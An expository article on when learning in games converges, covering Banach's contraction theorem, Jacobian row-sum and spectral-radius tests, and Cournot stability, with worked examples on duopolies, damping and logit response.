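# Contraction conditions for the convergence of learning in games

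## Games, fixed points and the contraction theorem

Learning in games is the study of what happens when players with their own goals repeatedly revise their behaviour in response to one another. For example, firms adjust their output, drivers switch routes and bidders change their bids. The players' behaviour may settle down or keep changing indefinitely. A contraction condition is one of the simplest guarantees that it settles. The condition applies to the map that takes the players' current behaviour to their behaviour in the next round, and it requires the map to shrink the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. The map then has exactly one fixed point, where behaviour stops changing, and learning converges to it from every starting point.

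The condition is strict enough that many ordinary games violate it. Explaining why requires a little game theory and a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922.

### Games and equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game by a set of players, a finite list of pure strategies (actions) for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A strategy profile $x$ contains one strategy for every player, and $x_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of all players except $i$. Since players randomise independently, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. The set of all profiles is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In other games a strategy is a number from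 an interval, such as a price or a quantity.

A best response is a strategy that gives player $i$ the highest expected payoff against $x_{-i}$. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In Nash's original note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the others' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself.

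Two small games will be useful. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails; one player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. In the battle of the sexes, two people choose between opera and football. Their payoffs are (2, 1) if both choose opera, (1, 2) if both choose football, and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through this game with numbers in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Both ways of meeting are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each person chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3. It is worse for both of them than either meeting, because they miss each other with probability 5/9 and each get an expected payoff of only 2/3.

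### Three operators whose fixed points are equilibria

An operator $F$ maps the current profile (or, for some learning rules, the current vector of payoff estimates) to the one the learning rule moves toward next. A fixed point is an $x^*$ with $F(x^*) = x^*$. Three operators cover most of the subject.

The best-response operator replaces each player's strategy with a best response to the others' current strategies. Its fixed points are Nash equilibria by definition.

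The logit-response operator has each player choose action $a$ with probability

$$F_i(x)(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u_i(a, x_{-i}))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, u_i(b, x_{-i}))},$$

where $u_i$ is the player's expected payoff and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the player reacts to payoff differences. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniform, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches best response. A fixed point here is a slightly different object, because every action keeps some probability, including the bad ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, named it a quantal response equilibrium and showed that, as the error in choice vanishes, the logit version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria. So logit response finds equilibria of a perturbed game.

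The gradient-step operator moves each player a little way in the direction that raises that player's own payoff, and then returns the result to the nearest allowed point:

$$F(x) = \Pi_X(x + \eta\, v(x)).$$

Here $v(x)$ stacks the players' own-payoff gradients, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_X$ is projection onto the strategy set $X$. The projection returns $x$ exactly when $v(x) \cdot (y - x) \le 0$ for every allowed $y$, which means that no player can improve their payoff to first order by moving in a permitted direction. If each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, then no player can gain from any unilateral change, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves this equivalence for every positive step size. Changing $\eta$ therefore does not move the fixed points, but it can change whether the iteration reaches them.

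### Banach's theorem

Call $F$ a contraction with modulus $q$ if

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le q\, d(x, y) \quad \text{for all } x, y, \text{ with } q < 1.$$

By Banach's theorem, a contraction $F$ that maps a complete space into itself has exactly one fixed point, and the sequence $x_0, F(x_0), F(F(x_0)), \ldots$ converges to it from any $x_0$ in the space. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Every closed subset of ordinary $n$-dimensional space is complete.

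The proof is short, and Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, sets it out in full. Apply the inequality over and over to two successive iterates: the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ is at most $q^t$ times the initial step. From time $t$ onwards the remaining steps add up to at most a geometric series,

$$(q^t + q^{t+1} + \cdots)\, d(x_0, x_1) = \frac{q^t}{1-q}\, d(x_0, x_1),$$

which goes to zero. So the iterates bunch together and have a limit. A contraction is continuous, so applying $F$ to the limit gives the limit back. For uniqueness, suppose $a$ and $b$ were both fixed. Then $d(a,b) = d(F(a), F(b)) \le q\, d(a,b)$, and two distinct points would have to be closer to each other than they are.

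Comparing the iterates with the fixed point itself gives the error bound

$$d(x_t, x^*) \le q^t\, d(x_0, x^*).$$

The contraction theorem applies, for example, to a duopoly in which two firms choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, production is free, and the price is $1 - x_1 - x_2$. Each firm's best response to the other's quantity $x_j$ is $(1 - x_j)/2$, so a change in one firm's quantity moves the other's response by half as much, and $q = 1/2$. In equilibrium, both firms choose 1/3. Starting from zero, both firms play 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, then 5/16. The error starts at 1/3 and exactly halves each round, so after ten rounds it is about 0.0003.

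The modulus $q$ strongly affects the speed of convergence. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 10 rounds at $q = 0.5$, 66 at $q = 0.9$ and 688 at $q = 0.99$.

Since $x^*$ is usually unknown, a bound in terms of observable steps is more useful. The series above gives one based on the initial step, and Conrad derives another that uses only the latest step: $d(x_t, x^*) \le \frac{q}{1-q}\, d(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. Conrad's example is $F(x) = \cos x$ on the interval from 0 to 1, where $q = 0.8415$ and the fixed point is near 0.739. Starting from 0, the bound based on the initial step guarantees an error below 0.001 only after 51 iterations, while the bound based on the latest step guarantees it after 22.

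Economists still use the theorem this way. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) studies consumers who influence one another's consumption, and bounds how strongly each consumer's best response reacts to the others' influence. Under a further condition, the best-response map is a contraction, so the game has a unique Nash equilibrium at every price vector. Distance is measured in a weighted sup norm, which is the largest coordinate difference after rescaling the coordinates.

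A map can contract in one norm and expand in another, so practical checks such as the row-sum test on the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) are always stated for a particular norm. Conrad illustrates a converse to Banach's theorem with the doubling map $x \mapsto 2x$ on the real line. The map and all its iterates have 0 as their only fixed point, so doubling is a contraction in some complete metric, even though it moves every nonzero number further from 0 in the usual distance. A contraction claim is therefore informative about learning only if strategies that are close in the chosen distance really are similar.

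### What Brouwer's theorem leaves open

Many games have equilibria even though their response maps are not contractions. The standard tool for proving existence is Brouwer's theorem of 1911, by which every continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point, whether or not the map is a contraction (in $n$-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded). Logit response is continuous and the set of mixed profiles is compact and convex, so a quantal response equilibrium exists at every finite $\beta$. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) uses this argument.

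Best response is more awkward, because a player who is indifferent between actions has many best responses, so the operator is no longer an ordinary function. Nash's 1950 proof handled this with Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to one-to-many maps. His 1951 proof instead used a continuous map. For each action, this map computes how much the player would gain by switching to it entirely, counting losses as zero. It then adds these gains to the current probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. At an equilibrium all the gains are zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged. Conversely, any profile that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. At least one of the actions a player uses does no better than that player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, rescaling would reduce the probability of the zero-gain action, and the profile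 would change.

The gradient step can also be used to prove that equilibria exist. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) does this with Brouwer's theorem alone for a broad class of games with changing states. The class includes ordinary Markov games, for which the original 1964 proof relied on Kakutani's theorem.

Brouwer's theorem does not give the number of fixed points or a way to find one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that iterating Nash's map fails to converge to an equilibrium. *Mean-Field Learning* (2012) gives a one-dimensional example in which iteration fails even though the fixed point is unique. The map $F(a) = 1/a$ sends the interval from 1/4 to 4 continuously into itself and has a single fixed point, at 1, but iterates starting at 4 alternate between 1/4 and 4 forever.

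### Why the shrinking factor must be uniform

The definition of a contraction requires one $q$ that works for all pairs of points. A map that only brings every pair strictly closer may have no fixed point. For example, $F(x) = x + e^{-x}$ on the non-negative line has slope $1 - e^{-x}$, which is below 1 everywhere, so any two distinct points move closer together. But $F(x) - x = e^{-x}$ is never zero, so there is no fixed point. Starting from 0, the iterates are 1, 1.37, 1.62, 1.82 and so on, growing without bound roughly like the logarithm of $t$.

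Banach's proof fails here because it needs the step lengths to have a finite sum. The steps shrink like $1/t$ instead of geometrically, and $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$ diverges. Far out on the line the slope rises towards 1, so no single $q < 1$ bounds it everywhere.

On a compact set, by a theorem of Michael Edelstein, strictly shrinking the distance between every pair of points is enough for a unique fixed point and for convergence to it. Mixed strategies in a finite game form a compact set, but uniform shrinking is still useful there because Edelstein's theorem gives no rate, and convergence can be slow. Conrad gives the map $x/(1+x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, which brings every pair closer but has slope exactly 1 at its fixed point, 0. Starting from 1, the value after $t$ steps is $1/(1+t)$, so a thousandfold reduction takes 999 steps, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times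 as many steps as the one before. A learning rule that updates payoff estimates may also work on an unbounded space, where strict shrinking alone does not guarantee convergence.

### Two equilibria rule out a contraction

By the uniqueness half of Banach's theorem, an operator that fixes more than one equilibrium of a game cannot be a contraction. If $F$ leaves two distinct equilibria $a$ and $b$ unchanged, then $d(F(a), F(b)) = d(a,b)$, so no $q < 1$ can work. This holds in every metric, so reweighting the coordinates does not help. The battle of the sexes has three equilibria, all fixed by Nash's map and by the gradient step at any step size, so neither operator is a global contraction. Coordination problems of this kind are common. Garrido-Merchán notes that a finite game may have exponentially many equilibria, and concludes that no operator resembling best response is a contraction in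 general.

One way to handle a game with several Nash equilibria is to use logit response, which changes the fixed points. When $\beta$ is small enough, only one quantal response equilibrium remains. Another way is to require a contraction only on a smaller closed region that $F$ maps into itself. Learning that starts in that region converges to the only fixed point there, but learning that starts outside it may converge to a different one.

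A unique equilibrium does not make the operator a contraction either. In matching pennies, if both players switch at once to their best responses, they move from heads-heads to heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads and back to heads-heads. Four rounds of best response therefore return each of these four profiles to itself. A contraction applied four times is still a contraction and has only one fixed point, so best response is not a contraction here. Any cycle of two or more profiles rules out a contraction, just as two equilibria do.

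### Four ways of updating

The operator $F$ determines the target $F(x_t)$, but the players can move towards it in different ways. Full replacement sets $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$, as in Banach's theorem. Damped iteration moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha(F(x_t) - x_t)$. Stochastic approximation is a damped iteration that uses noisy observations of $F(x_t)$, usually with a fraction $\alpha_t$ that shrinks over time. In batch updating, the players hold their strategies fixed for several rounds, average what they observe, and then update once.

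If $F$ is a contraction in some norm, the damped map is also a contraction, though a slower one, with modulus at most $1 - \alpha(1-q) < 1$. Damping can also produce convergence when $F$ is not a contraction and full replacement fails. The map $1/a$ cycled between 4 and 1/4 under full replacement. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the iterates from 4 are 2.125, 1.298, 1.034 and 1.0006, and they converge to 1.

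Noise makes convergence harder to prove, because Banach's theorem assumes that the players can evaluate $F$ exactly. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) derives conditions for logit response to be a contraction, but states that they cover exact responses and do not by themselves establish that a stochastic approximation converges.

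## The Jacobian test: row sums, weights and the choice of norm

The definition of a contraction compares every pair of points, which is impractical to check directly. For a differentiable operator, a bound on the partial derivatives is enough. The Jacobian $J(x)$ has entries $J_{ij}(x) = \partial F_i/\partial x_j$, the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the target changes when coordinate $j$ of the current profile changes. The row-sum test requires a single number $q < 1$ such that

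$$\sum_j |J_{ij}(x)| \le q \quad \text{for every row } i \text{ and every } x \in X.$$

If $X$ is convex, an operator that passes the test is a contraction with modulus $q$ in the sup norm $\|x\|_\infty$, the largest absolute value among the coordinates of $x$.

### Why small row sums are enough

Take two profiles $x$ and $y$ and one coordinate $i$. Along the straight segment from $y$ to $x$, $F_i$ is a function of one variable, so by the mean value theorem there is a point $z$ on the segment with

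$$F_i(x) - F_i(y) = \sum_j J_{ij}(z)\,(x_j - y_j).$$

Each difference $|x_j - y_j|$ is at most $\|x - y\|_\infty$, so the right-hand side is at most $q\,\|x-y\|_\infty$ in absolute value. This bound holds for every coordinate, so it holds for the largest one.

Convexity matters because $z$ must lie in $X$, where the bound on the derivatives applies. Suppose $X = [0,1] \cup [2,3]$, and $F$ equals 0 on the first interval and 3 on the second. The derivative is zero everywhere, yet both 0 and 3 are fixed points. Hefti (2014), in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models*, proves the general version for any norm and points out that it requires convexity but not compactness. The operator also need not be differentiable on the boundary.

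Hefti's theorem also has a converse. If $F$ is a contraction with modulus $q$ in some norm, then at every interior point the Jacobian stretches no vector by more than a factor of $q$ in that norm. For the sup norm, the largest stretch equals the largest row sum. So an operator with a row sum above 1 at some interior point is not a sup-norm contraction, although it may be a contraction in another norm. For instance, small column sums give a contraction in the norm that sums the absolute values of the coordinates.

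*Competition and Collusion in Two-Sided Markets with an Outside Option* (2025) uses sums of absolute derivatives to prove that a system of market shares has only one solution. It bounds how strongly the choices of buyers and sellers respond to the value of each option, and how strongly those values respond to participation. By the chain rule, the row sums of the combined map are at most the product of the two bounds, so the solution is unique if that product is below 1.

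### Best responses and diagonal dominance

For best responses, the slopes come straight from the payoffs. Suppose each player chooses one number and the payoff $u_i$ curves downward in the player's own strategy. An interior best response $b_i(x_{-i})$ sets $\partial u_i/\partial x_i$ to zero. Differentiating this equation with respect to an opponent's strategy $x_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i^2}\,\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i \partial x_j} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial b_i}{\partial x_j} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i \partial x_j}{\partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i^2}.$$

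The slope of a player's best response to an opponent's action is minus the cross derivative of the player's payoff, divided by the second derivative with respect to the player's own action. A player therefore reacts more strongly to an opponent who has a larger effect on the player's marginal payoff, and less strongly if the payoff is more sharply curved in the player's own action.

Let $H$ be the matrix with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 u_i/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, which is also the Jacobian of the stacked payoff gradients $v$. A row sum of best-response slopes is below 1 exactly when

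$$\sum_{j \ne i} |H_{ij}| < |H_{ii}|.$$

This is strict diagonal dominance, which means that a player's own strategy affects the player's marginal payoff more than all the opponents' strategies do together. The ratio of the two sides must also stay below a common $q < 1$, which is automatic on a compact set if the derivatives are continuous. Gabay and Moulin showed in 1980 that diagonal dominance implies a unique equilibrium. *On the Tikhonov well-posedness of concave games and Cournot oligopoly games* (2002) adds that, under its hypotheses, approximate equilibria converge to the true one as each player's possible gain from switching strategies shrinks to zero.

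Hefti shows that when each player chooses several variables, diagonal dominance is stricter than the row-sum test. Suppose a player's two variables have own second derivatives $-1$ and $-5$ and a cross derivative of 2, and no opponent affects the player. The payoff is concave and the best response is constant, so the row sums of its Jacobian are zero. But the first row of $H$ fails dominance, since 2 exceeds 1.

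### Weights and changes of unit

The plain test depends on the units in which the players' actions are measured. Suppose player 1's best response is $2x_2$ and player 2's is $0.3x_1$. The first row sum is 2, so the test fails. Starting from (1, 1), the players move to (2, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6), (1.2, 0.18) and (0.36, 0.36). The largest coordinate alternately rises and falls, but every two rounds it is multiplied by 0.6.

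To get a steady decline, measure player 1's strategy in units 2.5 times as large. The slopes become $2/2.5 = 0.8$ and $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$, so the game passes with $q = 0.8$. In general, choose a positive weight $w_i$ for each coordinate, measure distance by the largest $|x_i - y_i|/w_i$, and require

$$\sum_j |J_{ij}(x)|\, w_j \le q\, w_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } x.$$

When the Jacobian is a constant matrix $A$, suitable weights exist exactly when the spectral radius of $|A|$ is below 1, where $|A|$ is $A$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the example, this spectral radius is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.77$. One direction holds because a spectral radius never exceeds a matrix norm of this kind. For the other, take

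$$w = (I + |A| + |A|^2 + \cdots)\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The series converges when the spectral radius is below 1, and $|A|w = w - \mathbf{1}$. Every weighted row sum is therefore $1 - 1/w_i$, which is less than 1.

The spectral radius of $|A|$ is below 1 exactly when all leading principal minors of $I - |A|$ (the determinants of its top-left square blocks) are positive, so the condition can also be checked without computing eigenvalues. For two players, the condition is that the product of the slopes is below 1 in absolute value. Hogan's *A New Existence and Uniqueness Theorem for Continuous Games* uses the same kind of determinant condition, on a matrix derived from the best-response Jacobian, to prove that there is a unique equilibrium.

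If the Jacobian varies from point to point, one can replace each entry by its largest absolute value anywhere in $X$ and apply the same test to the matrix of these bounds. Weights that satisfy the test for this matrix also satisfy it for the Jacobian at every point. *On the Equilibrium Properties of Network Models with Heterogeneous Agents* proves a version of this result for systems in which agents interact in several ways at once. If the spectral radius condition fails, some system consistent with the bounds has more than one solution, so no weaker condition on the bounds alone can guarantee uniqueness.

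The matrix of absolute slopes, $|J(x^*)|$, also helps determine which strategies rational players can rule out. A strategy is dominated if another does better whatever the opponents choose. If the opponents' strategies lie within known ranges, a rational player's best responses lie within a range whose width depends on the absolute slopes. Repeating this reasoning shrinks all the ranges to a point if the spectral radius of $|J(x^*)|$ is below 1. Hefti reports Moulin's 1984 result that, except when the spectral radius equals 1, repeated deletion of dominated strategies near $x^*$ leaves only $x^*$ if and only if the spectral radius is below 1.

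### The spectral radius at the equilibrium

Taking absolute values discards the signs of the slopes, and opposite signs can cancel. The spectral radius of $J$ itself is never larger than that of $|J|$, and with three or more players it can be much smaller. In one of Hefti's examples, small deviations $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from equilibrium shift the three players' best responses by

$$d_2 - 2d_3, \qquad 2.5\,(d_1 - d_3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4d_1 - 2d_2.$$

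The row sums of the absolute slopes are 3, 5 and 6, and $|J|$ has spectral radius 4.47, so no choice of weights brings every row sum below 1. But the spectral radius of $J$ is about 0.71, so if the slopes are constant, simultaneous best response converges from every starting point.

When the slopes vary, a spectral radius below 1 at the fixed point guarantees convergence only from nearby. For any matrix and any small margin, there is a norm in which the matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral radius plus the margin. By continuity, the Jacobians at points close to $x^*$ also shrink distances in that norm. So $F$ is a contraction on a small ball around $x^*$, whose size depends on how quickly the slopes change. For example, the map $x^3$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 has slope 0 at its fixed point 0, but it also fixes $-1$ and 1.

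Even a small spectral radius at every point may not be enough, because different Jacobians can require different norms. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have spectral radius 0, but their product $AB$ multiplies the first coordinate by 4. If $A$ and $B$ both shrank vectors in some norm, $AB$ would too, so no such norm exists. A map with Jacobian $A$ at one interior point and $B$ at another is therefore not a contraction in any norm. This problem does not arise for best responses between two players with one-dimensional strategies. Each player's slope depends only on the other player's strategy, so at some profile both slopes are at or near their steepest. A uniform bound below 1 on the spectral radius therefore provides weights that work everywhere.

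Local tests can still prove uniqueness if they hold at every equilibrium. Hefti shows that a game has only one equilibrium if the best-response spectral radius is below 1 at every equilibrium, provided that the payoff gradients point inward at the boundary and the matrix $H$ is invertible at each equilibrium. Even then, learning that starts far from the equilibrium may cycle.

The plain row-sum condition, with every sum below a common $q < 1$, is the most demanding of the three. The weighted row-sum condition allows more games, and both give global convergence on a convex set. The condition on the spectral radius at the equilibrium is the least demanding, but it guarantees only local convergence unless the operator is linear.

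### Gradient steps

A gradient step without projection is $F(x) = x + \eta\, v(x)$, and its Jacobian is $I + \eta H$. Suppose $H$ has negative diagonal entries and is diagonally dominant with margin $\delta > 0$, so that $|H_{ii}| - \sum_{j \ne i}|H_{ij}| \ge \delta$ in every row and at every point. The absolute row sum of the step is

$$|1 - \eta|H_{ii}|| + \eta \sum_{j \ne i} |H_{ij}|.$$

If $\eta$ is at most $1/|H_{ii}|$ for every row and point, the first term is $1 - \eta|H_{ii}|$, and the whole sum is at most $1 - \eta\delta$. This bound is the modulus in the sup norm, with $\delta$ the dominance margin. Larger steps still give a contraction if $\eta$ is below 2 divided by the largest absolute row sum of $H$, but the players overshoot.

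In the Euclidean norm, ordinary straight-line distance, the argument uses monotonicity instead of dominance. Suppose that

$$(v(x) - v(y)) \cdot (x - y) \le -m\,\|x-y\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|v(x) - v(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|.$$

The first inequality is strong monotonicity with constant $m > 0$, and the second bounds how quickly the gradients change. Expanding the square gives

$$\|F(x) - F(y)\|^2 \le (1 - 2\eta m + \eta^2 L^2)\,\|x-y\|^2.$$

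The modulus is therefore $\sqrt{1 - 2\eta m + \eta^2L^2}$, which is below 1 when $\eta < 2m/L^2$. It is smallest at $\eta = m/L^2$, where it equals $\sqrt{1 - m^2/L^2}$.

Some games pass the Euclidean test even though their best responses diverge. Let the payoffs be $-x_1^2/2 + 3x_1x_2$ for player 1 and $-x_2^2/2 - 3x_1x_2$ for player 2. The best responses are $3x_2$ and $-3x_1$, so the distance from the equilibrium at zero triples every round. But the cross terms cancel in the monotonicity condition, so $m = 1$. Since $L = \sqrt{10}$, gradient play with $\eta = 0.1$ is a contraction with modulus $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$.

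Simultaneous best response can also converge where gradient play does not. In Hefti's three-player example, the players' own second derivatives are $-100$, $-100$ and $-1$. Gradient play multiplies each player's adjustment by the size of this curvature, so at the same distance from best response, the first two players move 100 times as fast as the third. Best response converges only because slopes of opposite signs balance each other, and the unequal speeds destroy that balance. The matrix $H$ has two positive eigenvalues, 55.48 and 1.05, so gradient play moves away from the equilibrium however small the steps are.

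This disagreement cannot occur in games that pass the absolute-value test. Gokhale, Davydov and Bullo (2023), in *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics*, treat the players as a network of interacting systems in continuous time. Each player $i$ has a strategy of one or more dimensions and minimises a cost that is strongly convex in that strategy, with constant $\mu_i$. The constant $\ell_{ij}$ bounds the influence of player $j$'s strategy on player $i$'s gradient. If the matrix with entries $\ell_{ij}/\mu_i$ and a zero diagonal has spectral radius below 1, then both gradient play and the best-response dynamics $dx/dt = F(x) - x$ are contractions.

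The two sufficient conditions coincide because the comparison matrix for gradient play is the one for best response with each row multiplied by $\mu_i$, and this scaling cannot change the stability of a matrix with no negative entries off the diagonal. Gokhale and colleagues also consider costs that depend on a player's own strategy and the average strategy. Such a game is a contraction if each player's own curvature exceeds their sensitivity to the average, regardless of the number of players.

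### Linear Cournot competition

Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, shows how much depends on the norm and the adjustment rule. The duopoly of the previous section extends to $n$ firms with free production and price $1 - \sum_j x_j$. Each firm's best response is

$$b_i(x_{-i}) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \sum_{j \ne i} x_j\Big),$$

so every slope is $-1/2$ and every row sum is $(n-1)/2$. The test passes only for two firms. Because all rows have the same sum, $(n-1)/2$ is also the spectral radius of the absolute matrix, and weights cannot help.

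In this game, the test correctly identifies whether simultaneous best response converges. In equilibrium, every firm produces $1/(n+1)$, and any deviation consists of an average error and differences between firms. Each round halves the differences, since the gap between two firms' best responses is half the gap between their outputs. It multiplies the average error by $-(n-1)/2$, because all firms cut back at once when they have all produced too much.

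With two firms the factor is $-1/2$, and the outputs converge. With three it is $-1$. Starting from zero, all three produce 1/2, then 0, then 1/2 again, and never settle at the equilibrium of 1/4. With four firms the factor is $-3/2$. If each starts at 0.21, slightly above the equilibrium of 0.2, each firm's output moves to 0.185, then 0.2225, then 0.16625, and the swings keep growing until the constraint that output cannot be negative limits them.

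Theocharis published this result in 1960. According to Puu (2006), Palander had made the argument about 20 years earlier, and Puu (2008) adds that Palander presented a substantial part of it at a Cowles Commission conference in 1936.

Firms react less strongly to each other when their products differ. *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2014) uses a parameter $\gamma$ to measure how closely the goods are related, from 0 for independent goods to 1 for identical ones. The slopes become $-\gamma/2$, and simultaneous best response converges when $\gamma < 2/(n-1)$. This limit is 2/3 for four firms, 1/2 for five and 2/5 for six.

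Rising marginal costs weaken reactions as well. If a firm's marginal cost rises by $c$ per unit of output, the slope of its best response is $-1/(2+c)$. Take three firms, two with free production and one with $c = 2$. The slopes are $-1/2$, $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, so the row sums are 1, 1 and 1/2, and the plain test narrowly fails. For games like this, in which player $j$ reacts to every opponent with the same slope $b_j$, Hefti derives the condition

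$$\sum_j \frac{|b_j|}{1 + |b_j|} < 1.$$

When all the slopes have the same sign, the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when the terms add up to less than 1. The three terms here are 1/3, 1/3 and 1/5, which add up to about 0.87, so a weighted test passes and the outputs converge.

### Damping the Cournot adjustment

Firms with free production can also converge by moving more cautiously. If each moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its best response, a round multiplies the differences between firms by $1 - \alpha/2$ and the average error by

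$$1 - \frac{\alpha(n+1)}{2}.$$

For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the first factor is between 0 and 1. The second is between $-1$ and 1 exactly when $\alpha < 4/(n+1)$. So with enough damping, the process converges for any number of firms, but the upper limit on $\alpha$ falls from 0.8 with four firms to about 0.36 with ten. With $\alpha = 1/2$, four firms that start from zero each produce 0.25, then 0.1875, then 0.203, and approach 0.2.

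The row sums do not show this improvement. For $\alpha \le 1$, the damped Jacobian has diagonal entries $1 - \alpha$ and off-diagonal entries $-\alpha/2$, so each absolute row sum is $1 + \alpha(n-3)/2$. With three or more firms, this is at least 1 for every positive $\alpha$, and weights do not change that. The damped map is still a contraction in the Euclidean norm whenever $\alpha < 4/(n+1)$, because its Jacobian is symmetric and so its Euclidean modulus equals its spectral radius. Guaranteed convergence is fastest at $\alpha = 4/(n+2)$, where the modulus is $n/(n+2)$, or 0.83 for ten firms.

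Damped best response is the same as gradient play here, because the gap between a firm's best response and its current output is half its payoff gradient. A damping fraction $\alpha$ corresponds to a gradient step $\eta = \alpha/2$, so gradient play converges when $\eta < 2/(n+1)$. The general Euclidean bound does not use the symmetry of $H$, so with $m = 1$ and $L = n+1$ it guarantees convergence only for $\eta < 2/(n+1)^2$.

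Economists replied to Theocharis along these lines within two years. *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) recounts that in 1961 McManus and Quandt moved the model to continuous time and had each firm adjust in proportion to its distance from best response. The classical equilibrium is then stable for any number of firms and any positive adjustment speeds. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky report that Fisher found in the same year that small adjustment steps or rising marginal costs can also stabilise the process in discrete time. Fisher still maintained that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers". Villanova and colleagues add "whatever that means", but the limit $4/(n+1)$ makes the remark precise, since the steps must be smaller when there are more sellers.

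The instability also depends on all firms moving at the same time. For symmetric games with one-dimensional strategies, Hefti compares the best-response slopes $a$ at which different processes are locally stable. Simultaneous best response needs $|a| < 1/(n-1)$, but continuous-time gradient play and best-response dynamics only need $-1 < a < 1/(n-1)$. Hefti's calculations give the same wider interval when players take turns. The Cournot slope of $-1/2$ lies in this interval for every $n$. If just one firm anticipates its rivals' next best responses while the others react to the last round, the process is stable for up to six firms.

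### Uniqueness without contracting best responses

The Cournot equilibrium is unique for every $n$, although simultaneous best response is a contraction only for two firms. *No-regret Learning in Cournot Games* (2019) includes a proof of uniqueness for concave, decreasing price functions and convex costs. The output that each firm would choose in an equilibrium with total output $s$ falls as $s$ rises, so these outputs sum to $s$ for only one value of $s$. In the linear game each firm would choose $1 - s$, and $n(1-s) = s$ gives $s = n/(n+1)$.

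Other uniqueness proofs do use contractions. Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera give conditions under which the best responses themselves are contractions, without requiring strictly concave profits. *Existence and Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium* (Long and Soubeyran, 1999) applies the contraction mapping theorem to marginal costs instead. A guess at the firms' average marginal cost determines total output, total output determines each firm's output, and those outputs imply a new average marginal cost. Under the paper's assumptions, the map from the guess to the new average has a slope between 0 and 1.

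With the linear price function and identical firms whose marginal cost is $cx_i$, this slope is

$$\frac{c}{1+c} \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For ten firms with $c = 1$ it is about 0.45, while the row sum of the best responses is 3. Long and Soubeyran's contraction proves that the ten firms have one equilibrium, but the firms do not adjust their outputs by this map. If they all switch to their best responses at once, the average error triples every round.

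## How much randomness makes logit response a contraction

In Cournot competition, best responses change smoothly with the rivals' outputs, so their slopes can be added up in the row-sum test. In a finite game, best responses jump. In a matching game, for example, two players each choose left or right, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If one player chooses left with probability 0.501, the other's best response is to choose left for certain, but at 0.499 it is to choose right for certain. A change of 0.002 in one player's probability therefore moves the other's response by 1, and the ratio of the second change to the first grows without limit as the two probabilities approach 1/2.

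The same thing happens in any finite game where a player's best action depends on what the others do. Expected payoffs are linear in the opponents' probabilities, so one action stays best until another ties with it, and then the best response switches to that one. Exact best response is therefore a contraction only if it never changes.

Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, describe the usual way to get a single response even at a tie, which is to reward the player for randomising. Suppose that action $a$ has expected payoff $z_a$, and the player chooses probabilities $p$ to maximise

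$$\sum_a p_a z_a \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a p_a \log p_a.$$

The second term is the entropy of $p$ divided by $\beta$. It is zero for a pure action and largest for uniform choice. The unique solution is the logit rule, with $p_a$ proportional to $e^{\beta z_a}$. The function from payoffs to these probabilities is called softmax. The logit rule also describes a player who adds an independent random error to each payoff and picks the action with the highest total, if the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution.

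*A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games* (Cominetti, Melo and Sorin, 2010) proves that a game's quantal response equilibria, the kind logit players reach, are exactly the Nash equilibria of the same game with the entropy terms added to the payoffs.

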